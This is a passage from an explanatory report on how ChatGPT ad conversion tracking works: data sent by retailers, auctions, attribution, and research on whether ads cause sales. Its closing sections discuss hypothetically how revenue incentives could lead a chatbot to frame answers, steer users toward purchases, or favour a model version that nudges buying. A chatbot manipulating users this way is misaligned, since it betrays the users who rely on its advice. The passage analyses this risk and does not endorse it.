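Each report must include the type of event. OpenAI has standard names for common events, including *order_created* for an order, *lead_created* for a sales inquiry and *registration_completed* for a sign-up, as well as names for installing or opening an app. Advertisers can also define custom events. The report also includes where the event took place, such as in a physical store or on a phone call. If the runner buys something in the retailer's shop and gives an email address at the till, the retailer can report that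 sale too.

The API accepts only events from the last seven days, so a retailer that uploaded its sales once a month would lose about three-quarters of them. It takes up to 1,000 events at a time and rejects the whole batch if one is faulty. Companies that don't want to build their own connection to the API can use services such as Hightouch, Tealium and LiveRamp, which *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* lists as ways to send conversion data from advertisers' existing systems.

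If the identifiers are missing, OpenAI can try to match the purchase to a user with other information. The most useful is probably the email address. The retailer sends a hash of the address, which is a string of 64 characters computed with a standard formula (SHA-256). The same address always produces the same string, and there is no practical way to run the formula backward. But OpenAI already has email addresses for many of its users, so it can compute their hashes and look for the one that the retailer sent. Hashing therefore hides the runner's address from a stranger who intercepts the report, but OpenAI can still identify the runner.

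OpenAI also encourages advertisers to turn on "automatic advanced matching" for the pixel, which it says improves matching and supplies more signals for optimization. Meta has a feature with the same name that looks in the forms customers fill in for details such as email addresses, and hashes them. OpenAI's version probably works similarly.

Once OpenAI has matched the purchase to an ad, an attribution rule determines whether the ad gets credit. The purchase is a click-through conversion if the user clicked the ad, or a view-through conversion if the user saw it but didn't click. Each kind has a time limit, called the attribution window. Suppose the retailer uses 14 days for clicks and one day for views. The runner clicked on Monday and bought on Thursday, so that purchase counts as a conversion. A friend's purchase would also count if the friend saw the ad on Monday, didn't click and bought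 shoes from the retailer that evening. A purchase made three weeks after a click would not count.

These windows are invented. According to OpenAI's help page, advertisers will be able to choose their own windows for clicks and views when the option is available. With a longer window, the retailer will count more conversions from the same sales. Crediting a sale to an ad doesn't show that the ad caused it.

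### What each side receives

Far more information about individuals goes from the retailer to OpenAI than comes back.

| | What the retailer can send OpenAI | What OpenAI shows the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Hashed email address and customer number, browser reference, browser type, IP address, country, city, postal code | Nothing about individuals |
| The purchase | Type and time of the action, order value, items bought, web address of the page | Number of conversions |
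| The ad | Identifier from OpenAI | Impressions, clicks, spending, click-through rate, average CPC and CPM |
| The conversation | Nothing, because OpenAI already has it | Nothing |

Everything in the first row is optional. OpenAI tells retailers not to send raw email addresses or any phone numbers, even hashed ones. The IP address and location are not hashed. The instructions don't limit the reports to customers who came from ChatGPT, so OpenAI may also learn about purchases by people who never saw the ad.

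By default, OpenAI may use the events a retailer reports for "future user-level personalization", so the report of a sale can affect which ads the runner sees later. The retailer can mark an event to prevent this use, and the runner has separate controls in ChatGPT's settings.

In return, the retailer gets totals. The counts of impressions and clicks refresh about every 15 minutes, while spending can lag by seven or eight hours. The retailer can't see which prompts led to an ad. Google shows search advertisers many of the queries that triggered their ads, and advertisers use them to exclude the queries that waste money. The shoe retailer can see that one ad sold more shoes than another, but not that the buyers had a race in six weeks.

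A retailer can still learn something about the people who click. For example, it can write an ad for runners with flat feet, give the ad a matching context hint, and add a tag to the link, which OpenAI allows. When a visitor arrives with that tag, the retailer can guess what the conversation was about. If the visitor then buys something, the retailer can connect that guess to a name. OpenAI hasn't shared the conversation, and the guess may be wrong, but the retailer has learned more than it could from a total.

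A partner's product casts further doubt on the promise that advertisers receive only totals. Rijo (2026), in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display*, reported in late October that StackAdapt, an ad-technology company that works with OpenAI, lets advertisers retarget people who saw an ad in ChatGPT. Retargeting means showing them further ads, in this case on other websites and internet-connected televisions. A retailer can recognize people who clicked, because they visited its site. To recognize people who only saw the ad, somebody has to link a view inside ChatGPT to a person or device outside it, and Rijo found no explanation of how or where this happens. OpenAI may do the matching without revealing any names to the retailer. But if those viewers can be shown another ad on their televisions, the information about who saw the first ad is no longer just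 a total.

### Four ways to buy

OpenAI has added ways of buying ads as its tracking improved.

| Option | What the advertiser bids | What it pays for | When it appeared in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views (CPM) | Maximum per thousand impressions | Impressions | February, at launch |
| Clicks (CPC) | Maximum per click | Clicks | May 5 |
| Conversions, click billing | Maximum per conversion | Clicks | By early September |
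| Conversions, impression billing | Maximum per conversion | Impressions | Between early September and early December |

TBPN Digest's *Eric Seufert* (2026), which summarizes an interview with the advertising analyst shortly before the launch, gives the first price as $60 per thousand impressions. At a click-through rate of 0.8%, that would be $7.50 per click. Seufert thought OpenAI was starting with a crude product to collect conversion data, and that it would take six to eighteen months to build something like Meta's system.

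In mid-April, Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026) listed conversion tracking among the critical parts still missing. Three weeks later, when OpenAI added pay-per-click pricing, The AI Ad Economy included the pixel and the Conversions API among that week's new features.

It is less certain when conversion bidding began. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Keeps Rolling Out Major Ad, Targeting Updates* (2026) reported changes to bidding on July 7, which may have included conversion bidding. By early September, OpenAI's developer documentation described it as in open beta and listed clicks as the only way to pay. Impression billing came later. So OpenAI took less than seven months to go from its first ad to campaigns that use sales data to choose whom to reach, which is near the fast end of Seufert's estimate.

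OpenAI's help pages rule out paying per conversion for ChatGPT ads, although some press reports have said advertisers can now do so. The mistake is easy to make because advertisers do enter an amount per conversion. OpenAI's developer documentation calls this amount a "CPA bid", and a Digiday headline in May said OpenAI was promising "CPA bidding". But the system uses the amount only to decide how hard to compete. A retailer that enters $100, gets 30 clicks at $4 each and sells nothing still owes OpenAI $120.

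The bid doesn't guarantee an average cost per sale either. If fewer people buy than the system predicted, the retailer pays more per sale than it planned, and OpenAI still earns money from the clicks.

### An auction with a conversion bid

To compare a bid per click with a bid per conversion, the auction has to convert both into the same unit. The natural one is the expected payment per thousand impressions:

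*click bid: bid per click × predicted click rate × 1,000*

*conversion bid: bid per conversion × predicted click rate × predicted conversion rate × 1,000*

Suppose two shoe retailers want the ad spot below the chatbot's answer to the runner, and their ads are equally relevant. Advertiser A bids $4 per click. Advertiser B also pays per click, but its campaign is optimized for conversions and caps its bid at $60 per conversion. All the numbers are invented.

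| | Advertiser A | Advertiser B |
|---|---|---|
| Bid | $4 per click | $60 per conversion |
| Predicted click rate | 1% | 0.9% |
| Predicted conversions per click | not needed | 8% |
| Bid per click | $4.00 | $4.80 |
| Bid per thousand impressions | $40.00 | $43.20 |

B wins, although users are less likely to click its ad. To match A's $40, B has to pay about $4.44 per click for every nine clicks. If the predictions are right, those nine clicks produce 0.72 sales, so B pays about $55.56 per sale, a little under its cap.

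OpenAI earns more because B is in the auction. If the next bidder after A had offered $30 per thousand impressions, A would have won without B and paid $30. With B bidding, the price is $40. A can take the spot back by bidding more than $4.32 per click, and would then pay $4.32. B's conversion data therefore raise the price for both advertisers.

A small difference in relevance could reverse the result. If the system gave A a weight 10% higher than B's, A's score would be 44 and A would win, paying about $3.93 per click.

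With impression billing, B would pay the $40 for a thousand impressions however many people clicked, so B would bear the loss if the prediction was too high. If six people clicked instead of the predicted nine, OpenAI would still receive $40, compared with $26.67 under click billing.

With impression billing, the system also counts eligible purchases by people who saw the ad but didn't click. Suppose there are 0.3 of these per thousand impressions, on top of the 0.72 from clicks. B's bid rises from $43.20 to $61.20, so it can beat competitors with higher bids. Against A it still pays $40, but its reported cost per sale falls from $55.56 to $39.22, even though B may not have sold any more shoes.

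OpenAI strongly recommends impression billing, telling advertisers on its help page that "selecting Clicks will lower your conversions". It argues that people often see a product in ChatGPT, think about it and come back later without clicking, which is reasonable for something like running shoes. But some of the difference in conversions comes from counting more purchases, and impression billing is also safer for OpenAI.

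### How reported sales change the next ad

OpenAI needs data on past sales to predict the 8% in the example. When the retailer reports the runner's purchase, the system gains an example of an ad, a user and a conversation that led to a sale. A click with no reported purchase is treated as an example that didn't lead to one. OpenAI hasn't published which details go into the prediction, but it says its ad system considers the conversation's context and intent as well as expected outcomes.

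The gain comes from distinguishing between conversations. Suppose half of B's clicks come from people with a race in six weeks, 12% of whom buy, and the other half from people vaguely thinking about taking up running, 2% of whom buy. A system that knew only the 7% average would bid $37.80 per thousand impressions for B in both kinds of conversation, and B would lose to A every time.

Once the system has learned the difference, it bids $64.80 for B in the first kind of conversation and $10.80 in the second. B wins the people who are about to buy, and A gets the others. A's clicks cost the same as before or less, but fewer of them lead to sales. A can't see why, because it gets no report on the conversations. The obvious remedy is for A to set up conversion tracking too.

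Advertisers also have a reason to report every sale they can. If B's tracking missed half of its sales, those buyers would be counted as people who clicked and left without buying. The predicted conversion rate would fall from 8% to 4%, B's bid would fall to $21.60, and B would lose to A. Sending more customer data, such as hashed email addresses, helps OpenAI find the missing sales. A retailer that holds back data to protect its customers' privacy may therefore lose auctions to one that doesn't.

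The system needs many sales to learn from. At B's rates, 10,000 impressions bring 90 clicks and about seven purchases. That number could easily be three or twelve by chance, so a small shop's results are weak evidence of whether its true conversion rate is 4% or 12%. The system could presumably use data from similar advertisers, but OpenAI still advises choosing an event that happens often enough.

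A shop with few sales might choose newsletter sign-ups instead. These are more frequent, but the system will then look for people who sign up for newsletters, who may not be the people who buy shoes. The retailer can choose only one event per campaign, and changing it requires creating a new campaign.

A reported purchase could be good or bad for the runner. If OpenAI knows that they have bought shoes, it can stop showing them shoe ads, unlike the many websites that keep advertising a product to people who already own it. But it can also infer that they are likely to spend money after clicking on an ad, which makes them worth more to the next advertiser.

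## What are conversion data worth, and do they show that an ad worked?

In the first months of ChatGPT advertising, a shoe retailer could see how many people viewed and clicked its ad but not how many then bought shoes. Digiday's *OpenAI builds tool to track whether ChatGPT ads convert* called this the ads' most significant limitation. Most of the money spent on the ads came from test and innovation budgets, which marketers set aside for experiments. The larger performance budgets go to companies like Google and Meta, where marketers can point to sales.

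Sebastian Bonnet of the agency Impressive said in AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* (2026) that his clients expect clear conversion data, and that ChatGPT was "a harder internal sell" without them. Joel Brooker, who founded another agency, said that without tracking "you are guessing".

OpenAI had introduced the pixel, the Conversions API and pay-per-click pricing by early May. AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reported conversion-optimized campaigns on August 3, and EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions* interpreted them as an answer to the same complaint. Both agencies welcomed the first of these tools. But MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* (2026) reported on August 31 that many agencies were still not getting the performance they expected, even though advertisers could now count their sales. Conversion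 tracking may show some advertisers that they are making few sales.

### What purchase data add

Purchase data show the retailer what it sold, and they also let the platform look for people who will buy instead of people who will click. The best estimate of what this is worth comes from *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024), which reports a randomized experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. "Offsite" data are what pixels and similar tools report from advertisers' own websites and apps. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta at the time. Meta benefits from the conclusion that such data are valuable, but an experiment like this needs access to its systems.

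The researchers took live campaigns that Meta was steering toward likely buyers. They left the steering unchanged for a small share of each campaign's traffic. For another small share, they had Meta steer the ads toward likely clickers, which it can do using only data from inside its own apps. In both shares, Meta randomly withheld the ad from some of the people it was about to reach and showed them the next ad in line. The researchers compared purchases by these people with purchases by the others who were due to see the ad, to measure how many customers it won. The pixels reported purchases throughout, so the researchers could count sales even where Meta wasn't using them to steer the ads.

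With purchase data, the median cost of gaining one extra customer was $38.16. Optimizing ads for clicks instead made them less effective, and the median loss of effectiveness raised that cost by 31%, to $49.93. Small advertisers lost more than large ones.

The cost of an extra customer varied widely between advertisers. In the preliminary figures of a 2022 draft, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*, it was about $5 at the tenth percentile and $173 at the ninetieth. The researchers also checked who was still buying six months later. In the 2023 version, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers*, winning a long-term customer cost 16% more without the purchase data, so the data were also helping advertisers find people who kept buying.

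The experiment is also partial evidence against an old objection to conversion-optimized campaigns, which also appears in the 2022 draft. The system looks for people who will buy, whether or not the ad changes their minds, so it could end up finding people who were about to buy anyway. But the researchers counted only customers who bought because of the ads, and optimizing for purchases still won more of them per dollar, at least on Meta.

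Conversion data are valuable to the platform because they let advertisers pay more for ads. An advertiser that was willing to pay $49.93 for an extra customer could pay 31% more for the same number of ads once it had the data. An ad that sold for 3 cents might then sell for 3.9 cents. That gain is useful but much smaller than the doubling in the earlier invented example.

The true figure for ChatGPT could be higher or lower. The experiment changed only what Meta's system was set to predict and left its other data in place, so losing all purchase data might have an effect larger than 31%. OpenAI's system is also newer and has less past data to learn from. On the other hand, a runner's conversation may already reveal so much about what they intend to buy that past purchases add little. The experiment also included only campaigns that met Meta's recommended minimum of 50 purchases a week. At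 Advertiser B's invented rates, which include 0.72 pairs sold per thousand impressions, a shoe shop would need almost 70,000 impressions a week to reach that minimum, costing nearly $2,800.

### What Apple's limits cost Meta

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, and Meta could no longer track many of the purchases its ads had led to. According to the 2022 draft, the large ad platforms together lost more than $140 billion in market value immediately afterward.

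That was investors' guess about the future. In February 2022, Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, estimated that the change would cost the company about $10 billion in revenue that year, roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue of $118 billion. Meta had campaigned against Apple's policy and had reason to make the damage sound large.

Meta's revenue fell by about 1% in 2022, but a strong dollar, a weak advertising market and competition from TikTok also hurt it. Revenue grew by 16% in 2023, although Apple had not relaxed its rule. A platform that loses purchase data can improve its predictions and find other signals, but a one-week experiment cannot capture these changes.

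Ad prices show a similar pattern. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023) cites a study by Johnson, Shriver and Du in which ads sold for 52% less when advertisers could not track the user. The figure covers all kinds of tracking, so purchase data account for only part of the difference.

### Credited sales and caused sales

Wernerfelt and colleagues counted the customers gained because of ads. An ordinary campaign report counts the sales that an attribution rule credits to the ads, and the two numbers can differ greatly.

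Suppose a retailer randomly splits 200,000 people into two equal groups. It spends $10,000 on ads to the first group, which makes 1,000 purchases, and the platform credits all of them to the ads. The second group, called a holdout, sees no ads and makes 800 purchases, so the ads caused about 200 sales. If the retailer earns $30 per sale before advertising costs, the platform's count implies a $20,000 profit, while the comparison with the holdout implies a loss of about $4,000.

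| | Credited to the ads | Caused by the ads |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000 | 200 |
| Ad cost per sale | $10 | $50 |
| Earnings before ad cost | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| Result after ad cost | $20,000 profit | $4,000 loss |

A retailer that sees only the first column will want to buy more ads when it should stop. Advertisers bid according to the results they believe their ads produce, so conversion tracking can also raise the price of an ad that causes few sales.

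Attribution can also miss sales. A runner may see an ad for a shoe in ChatGPT, search for the shoe a few days later and buy it without ever clicking the ad. Digiday pointed out that a report could undercount ChatGPT's contribution in such cases. In *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner's finance conversions* (Constantin, 2026), Hila Gil-Dotan, chief marketing officer of Natural Intelligence, which owns the comparison site BestMoney, argues for measuring "lift, not last click". Lift is the increase in sales over a group that did not get the ads, so it includes sales the ads caused without a click and excludes those that would have happened anyway.

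### eBay turns off its ads

The best-known demonstration of the difference is *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015), which describes what happened when eBay stopped buying search ads.

The first test covered ads that appeared when people searched for eBay by name. In March 2012 eBay stopped buying these ads on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines but kept buying them on Google for comparison. Of the visits that would have come through the ads, 99.5% came through the free search results instead. These visitors were already trying to reach eBay, and the ad was just the first link they saw.

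eBay also tested ads on searches that did not name it, such as searches for a kind of guitar. These ads might have been more effective because the people searching had not asked for eBay. The company switched them off on Google in about 30% of US regions for 60 days and compared sales with the other regions. The estimated increase in sales from the ads was well under 1%, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers estimated a return of minus 63%, a loss of 63 cents on every dollar spent. An ordinary statistical analysis of eBay's past spending and sales had produced an estimate of more than 1,600%.

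The ads did work on people who were new to eBay or rarely bought there. But eBay spent most of the money on regular customers, who clicked the ads and bought what they would have bought anyway.

eBay is an extreme case because almost everyone had heard of it and it ranked well in free search results. A small shoe retailer that nobody knows has fewer customers who would find it without help. Its credited sales may be much closer to the sales its ads cause.

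### Can statistics replace a holdout?

An advertiser that runs a holdout loses some sales if the ads work. A platform could instead compare people who saw an ad with similar people who did not, and adjust for the differences between them.

Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer tested this in *Close Enough?* (2023) with 663 large experiments at Facebook. Each experiment had a holdout group, which gave a fairly good estimate of the ads' true effect. The researchers then ignored the holdout group and tried to recover the effect with two statistical methods, using more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, far more than most advertisers have.

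| Median lift | Early steps, such as page views | Final steps, such as purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment with a holdout | 29% | 5% |
| Double machine learning | 83% | 24% |
| Matching similar users | 173% | 64% |

Double machine learning uses one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict who buys, then measures whether seeing the ad and buying are still linked after accounting for both predictions. It was the better method, but its median estimate for purchases was still nearly five times that of the experiments. Facebook had shown the ads to people it expected to respond, and adjusting for even 5,000 facts about them did not fully correct for that selection.

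The median lift of 5% also makes the invented retailer look lucky, because its ads raised sales by 25%.

### Why holdouts often give no clear answer

Even with a holdout, chance can make it hard to tell whether an ad worked. In the invented example, purchases in each group would vary by chance, so the true number of extra sales could easily be anywhere from about 120 to 280, and the cost per extra sale anywhere from about $35 to $85. If the lift were 5%, the groups would make about 840 and 800 purchases, and a difference of 40 could easily arise even if the ad had no effect.

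Purchases also differ in size, which makes an ad's effect even harder to measure. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Randall Lewis and Justin Rao (2015) examined 25 large experiments by American retailers and financial brokerages, which together had spent $2.8 million on ads. The typical retail customer spends an average of $7 during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend hundreds of dollars. The ads cost 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of its sales revenue as profit before advertising costs.

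The ads have to raise sales by 28 cents per person to break even, and by 35 cents to earn a 25% return. The retailer is looking for a difference of 7 cents in sales that vary by $75 from person to person. With a million people in each group, the margin of error is about 21 cents. A campaign that really earns 25% could therefore appear to lose half the money spent on it or to double it.

That test would require $140,000 of ads. Lewis and Rao calculated that a useful answer typically takes more than 10 million person-weeks of data, such as 5 million people observed for two weeks each. For the median campaign in their data, the range of plausible returns was over 100 percentage points wide. Large companies often can't tell whether their ads are profitable, and a shoe shop with $3,000 to spend couldn't find out from its own test.

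This result also means an agency that sees no lift from a small ChatGPT campaign has learned very little about whether the ads work.

### The runner who was going to buy anyway

A chatbot may be especially good at finding people who are about to buy, since they often say so. In the earlier example, among people who clicked on the ad, 12% of those with a race in six weeks bought shoes, compared with 2% of those vaguely thinking about running. Suppose 11% of the first group but only 0.5% of the second would have bought from the same retailer without the ad.

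| Per 100 clicks | Race in six weeks | Vaguely thinking about running |
|---|---|---|
| Credited sales | 12 | 2 |
| Sales without the ad | 11 | 0.5 |
| Sales caused by the ad | 1 | 1.5 |

The system described earlier would bid six times as much for the runner with a race, although the ad is more likely to cause a purchase by the other person. This is because it learns from reported purchases, which don't show who would have bought anyway. The numbers in this example are invented, and Wernerfelt and colleagues found that using purchase data to target ads does win extra customers on Meta. However, many of Meta's users are looking at photographs of their friends when an ad appears, so they are less likely to be close to buying than someone asking ChatGPT for shoe advice.

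ChatGPT's unpaid answers add a complication that Facebook doesn't have. ChatGPT may recommend a shoe in its answer and then show the retailer's ad for the same shoe underneath. If the runner clicks the ad and buys the shoe, the ad gets the credit, even if it was the recommendation that persuaded the runner.

eBay could stop paying for searches for its own name because it knew which searches triggered its ads. ChatGPT advertisers don't get that information, and OpenAI has no plans for reports on individual prompts, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. A retailer therefore can't tell how many of its buyers had already asked for it by name. If it has access to negative phrases, it could try listing its own name and see whether total sales fall.

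EMARKETER reports that brands can also upload lists of customers' email addresses to define an audience. If an advertiser can use such a list to exclude its regular customers, it could avoid eBay's most expensive mistake, which was paying to advertise to regular customers who would have bought anyway.

### Credit without a click

View-through conversions show the problem most clearly, because the only link between the ad and the sale is that the ad was on the screen. Suppose a large retailer shows an ad to a million people who are asking about shoes, and 0.2% of them would have bought something from the retailer within a day anyway. If none of them click, the report can show 2,000 view-through conversions even if nobody noticed the ad.

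OpenAI was cautious at first about crediting purchases to ad views. In August it began showing some advertisers the purchases made within one day of seeing an ad, according to *ChatGPT Ads gains view-through conversions with a fixed 1-day window* (Rijo, 2026). If a purchase followed both a view and a click, the click got the credit. OpenAI left purchases credited to views out of the main conversion total, the cost per conversion and the bidding. Rijo remarked that OpenAI was publishing the number without endorsing it as a measure of performance.

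The later campaigns billed by impression do not keep that separation, because they count eligible purchases made without a click. Some of those buyers came back because of the ad and others ignored it. Only a comparison with a holdout group, which is not shown the ad, can show how many buyers were in each category.

### Lift tests for ChatGPT ads

OpenAI has been planning for such comparisons since the spring. Digiday's *OpenAI turns on cost-per-click ads inside ChatGPT* described OpenAI's search for a head of advertising measurement, whose duties would include incrementality testing. In its October 5 post, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, OpenAI said it was working with the companies Haus, Measured and WorkMagic to explore experiments based on geography. Sina Finance (2026) reported that the aim is to help advertisers understand the causal effect of the ads.

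Ten of the other partners that OpenAI named provide attribution. They address a different worry, which Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* described as a platform "marking its own homework". An outside company may count the sales credited to ads more honestly than the company selling them, but its count still doesn't show whether the ads caused those sales.

In a geographic experiment like eBay's, the retailer runs ads in some regions but not others, then compares total sales. This doesn't require tracking individual users, so it works even when browsers block tracking and buyers never click. Advertisers can already include or exclude places in their ChatGPT campaigns, so a retailer could run a rough version on its own. The results are imprecise because there are far fewer regions than people, and a local race or a week of rain can change shoe sales more than the ads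 do. Even eBay, which ran its test for 60 days across much of the United States, could conclude only that its return was probably between minus 124% and minus 3%.

*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* relays some early results from the announcement. WorkMagic found a statistically significant lift for Dose, a wellness brand, and 67% of the extra purchases came from new customers. This is the most relevant result so far, because it concerns sales that the ads caused. The large share of new customers is also encouraging, since they were the people eBay's ads worked on. But statistical significance means only that chance is unlikely to explain the lift. Nobody can tell whether Dose made money from the ads without knowing the size of the lift and the cost of the ads.

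The result for WeightWatchers is weaker evidence. DV Rockerbox, a measurement company, found that WeightWatchers' credited cost per conversion was 15.3% lower in ChatGPT than its average for paid search. This doesn't show that ChatGPT was the better buy, because ads may have caused a different share of the credited sales in each channel. Suppose the cost was $84.70 in ChatGPT and $100 in search, and ads caused half of the search sales. If ads caused only 40% of the ChatGPT sales, each extra sale would cost about $212 in ChatGPT and $200 in search. If they caused 60%, the cost in ChatGPT would be about $141. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI gains 20 measurement partners for ChatGPT Ads*, called the 15.3% a vendor's figure and asked which of the results came with spending, dates and sample sizes.

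Meta's Conversion Lift randomly makes some users in an advertiser's audience ineligible for that advertiser's ads. This gives a more precise answer than comparing regions, because there are many more users than regions. But only a small minority of Meta's advertisers use such tools, according to the 2022 draft by Wernerfelt and colleagues.

Small advertisers might benefit from other companies' tests. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) uses experiments at Meta to train a model that predicts the lift of campaigns run without a holdout. Its data include 52.5 billion ad impressions. If OpenAI ran enough randomized tests with large advertisers, it could give a shoe shop a similar estimate and direct ads to people whose minds the ads would change.

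## How could measuring conversions lead to a worse product?

A company can count its advertisers' sales without treating its users any worse. The argument that it will end up treating them worse has several steps:

1. Conversion tracking raises the price that advertisers will pay for an ad.
2. At a higher price, each additional ad earns the company more.
3. The company judges its teams by revenue, which it can measure within days, while users who lose trust may take months to leave.
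4. It therefore keeps changes that raise revenue, even some that will cost it more than they bring in.
5. When it can't add more ads, it looks for revenue in the design of the ads, the data it collects, the conversations it encourages and, finally, the answers.

The evidence for the first step is fairly good, since advertisers on Meta saved enough by using purchase data that they could pay about 31% more for the same ads. The second step is true, but it doesn't show that the company should add more ads.

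### Do more expensive ads lead to more ads?

If ad revenue were all that mattered, the price of an ad would not affect how many ads the company should show. When the price doubles, an extra ad earns twice as much, but each user who leaves because of it also costs the company twice as much revenue. Suppose a free user sees 10 ads a month and the company is considering an 11th. The extra ad would raise monthly revenue per user from 30 to 33 cents at 3 cents an ad, or from 60 to 66 cents at 6 cents an ad. The gain is 10% either way, so the extra ad pays unless it drives away more than about 9% of users.

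However, a free user also costs money to serve and may subscribe later. The table uses invented values to show what share of users the company could lose before the 11th ad stopped being profitable.

| What else matters about a free user, per month | At 3 cents an ad | At 6 cents an ad |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 9% |
| Answers cost 20 cents | 23% | 13% |
| The chance of a subscription is worth 30 cents | 5% | 6% |

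If answering a user's questions costs 20 cents and the user sees 10 ads at 3 cents each, the company makes only 10 cents and has little to lose by annoying them. At 6 cents an ad, it makes 40 cents, so higher ad prices give it more reason to be careful. But if free users matter mainly because some of them will subscribe, higher ad prices make the company less careful. OpenAI's free users cost money and sometimes subscribe, so it's unclear from this arithmetic whether higher ad prices would make OpenAI more or less careful.

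A company that counted everything correctly might therefore respond to better measurement by showing fewer ads. The pessimistic argument holds only if the company counts the gain and overlooks the loss, or if its users can't easily leave.

### A gain in week two, a loss in month 16

In another invented example, a company shows more ads. This raises revenue per user by 8% at once, but an extra 0.5% of users leave each month. If the number of users would otherwise have stayed the same, monthly revenue after *n* months, as a multiple of its old level, is:

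*1.08 × 0.995ⁿ*

| Months after the change | Users (before = 100) | Monthly revenue (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 108 |
| 6 | 97.0 | 104.8 |
| 12 | 94.2 | 101.7 |
| 15 | 92.8 | 100.2 |
| 16 | 92.3 | 99.7 |
| 36 | 83.5 | 90.2 |

Monthly revenue falls below its old level in month 16. The company's total revenue stays ahead for 30 months, because the later losses take that long to cancel out the early gains.

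Before making the change, the company would probably test it for two weeks on a random group of users. If users take longer than that to give up on a product, the company will see a gain of 8% and no loss. If they leave at a steady rate, it will see the same gain and a loss of about a quarter of a percent. A company with hundreds of millions of users can detect a loss that small, but it also has to realize that the loss will recur every month while the gain happens only once.

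The loss of users might not recur. If the only people who leave are those who can't stand ads, and they have all gone after a year, revenue settles 1.7% above its old level and the change was good for the company. A two-week test can't distinguish this case from the one in the table.

The problem may not show up in the total number of users either. The number of people using ChatGPT each week grew by roughly 3% a month between February and December. Losing an extra 0.5% of users a month would have slowed that growth, but the total would still have risen. The company could keep a holdout group on the old number of ads for a year or two and compare, but a team that waits for the result gives up the 8% in the meantime.

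### Why good numbers can distort a job

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a general version of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when only some of them are easy to measure. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of whatever the tests cover. Similarly, a factory that pays workers by the piece may get more pieces but lower quality, or its workers may stop looking after the machines.

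In the model, the worker divides effort among the tasks and receives fixed pay plus a bonus for measured results. With two tasks, this is:

*pay = fixed amount + b₁ × measured result of task 1 + b₂ × measured result of task 2*

Suppose an hour of effort is equally tiring whichever task it goes into. The worker will spend the next hour on whichever task pays more. If the employer can't measure task 2, it can't pay a bonus for it, so *b₂* is zero and any bonus for task 1 pulls effort away from task 2. When both tasks matter, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus, even though task 1 is easy to measure. More generally, the harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the case for a bonus on the measurable one.

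A chatbot company can measure how much ad revenue it raises, but it is hard to measure how well it keeps users' trust. Conversion tracking improves only the revenue figures. The theory recommends modest rewards for raising revenue in this situation, but managers may offer large ones because they now have revenue figures they believe.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. Only the first person then needs strong incentives. A chatbot company could give revenue targets to its ad team but not to the people who train the model. NYU Stern wants regulators to require this kind of separation. It would do less to limit the number of ads, because the ad team could still meet its target by crowding the screen, and the whole company would lose the users who left.

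### From the number of ads to the answers

People will accept only so many ads in a conversation. A team that has reached that limit and still has to raise revenue could make the ads look more like the chatbot's answers. If this gets 10% more clicks, campaigns billed by the click bring in 10% more revenue without showing more ads. The team could also collect more data to better predict who will buy.

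OpenAI could then try to influence what people talk about. If ChatGPT's suggested follow-up questions raised the share of questions with direct commercial intent from about 20% to 22%, OpenAI would have 10% more conversations of the kind advertisers want most. *Ads, Incentives, and Destiny*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says OpenAI could also use Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that prepares updates before the user asks, to favor topics that support lucrative ads. Conversion data would show which topics those are. Some users would welcome an offer to compare shoe prices, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether such a change had made the product worse.

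Ads could affect the answers even if the company never sold a recommendation and kept the ad system separate from the answering model in every conversation. Suppose the company is choosing between two versions of that model. They score equally well on tests of quality, but version B ends more of its answers with things to buy, and people who use it click on 3% more ads. If ad revenue is one of the figures the company looks at, it will release version B. A runner whose old shoes are good for another 200 miles will then be slightly more likely to hear about new ones. The company can avoid this by keeping ad revenue out of the figures it uses to choose models.

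*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of commercial influence on a chatbot. The chatbot can mention a product, frame a subject in a way that favors a type of product, steer the user toward an action, or gradually change what the user wants. In an example of framing, a chatbot tells a tired person about vitamin deficiencies instead of their lifestyle because supplement makers have paid for that emphasis. The reply need not name a product or contain a false statement, so there is nothing obvious to label as advertising.

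Framing is also hard to sell, because there is no single ad to count. Qiu and Mei think the closest existing way to charge for steering people toward actions is payment per action, which requires conversion tracking. Better tracking could therefore create a market for influence that advertisers can't easily buy today, though they would still have trouble proving that the chatbot's advice caused the action. Qiu and Mei found that, as of May 2026, the major chatbots with ads kept the ads visibly separate from the answers.

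### Bias that nobody paid for

A similar question arises with search engines, which also show unpaid results next to ads. *Integration and Search Engine Bias* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2014) analyzes a monopoly search engine that sends each user to one of two websites. All three make their money from ads, which users dislike. The websites don't pay the search engine, so it seems to have no reason to favor either one.

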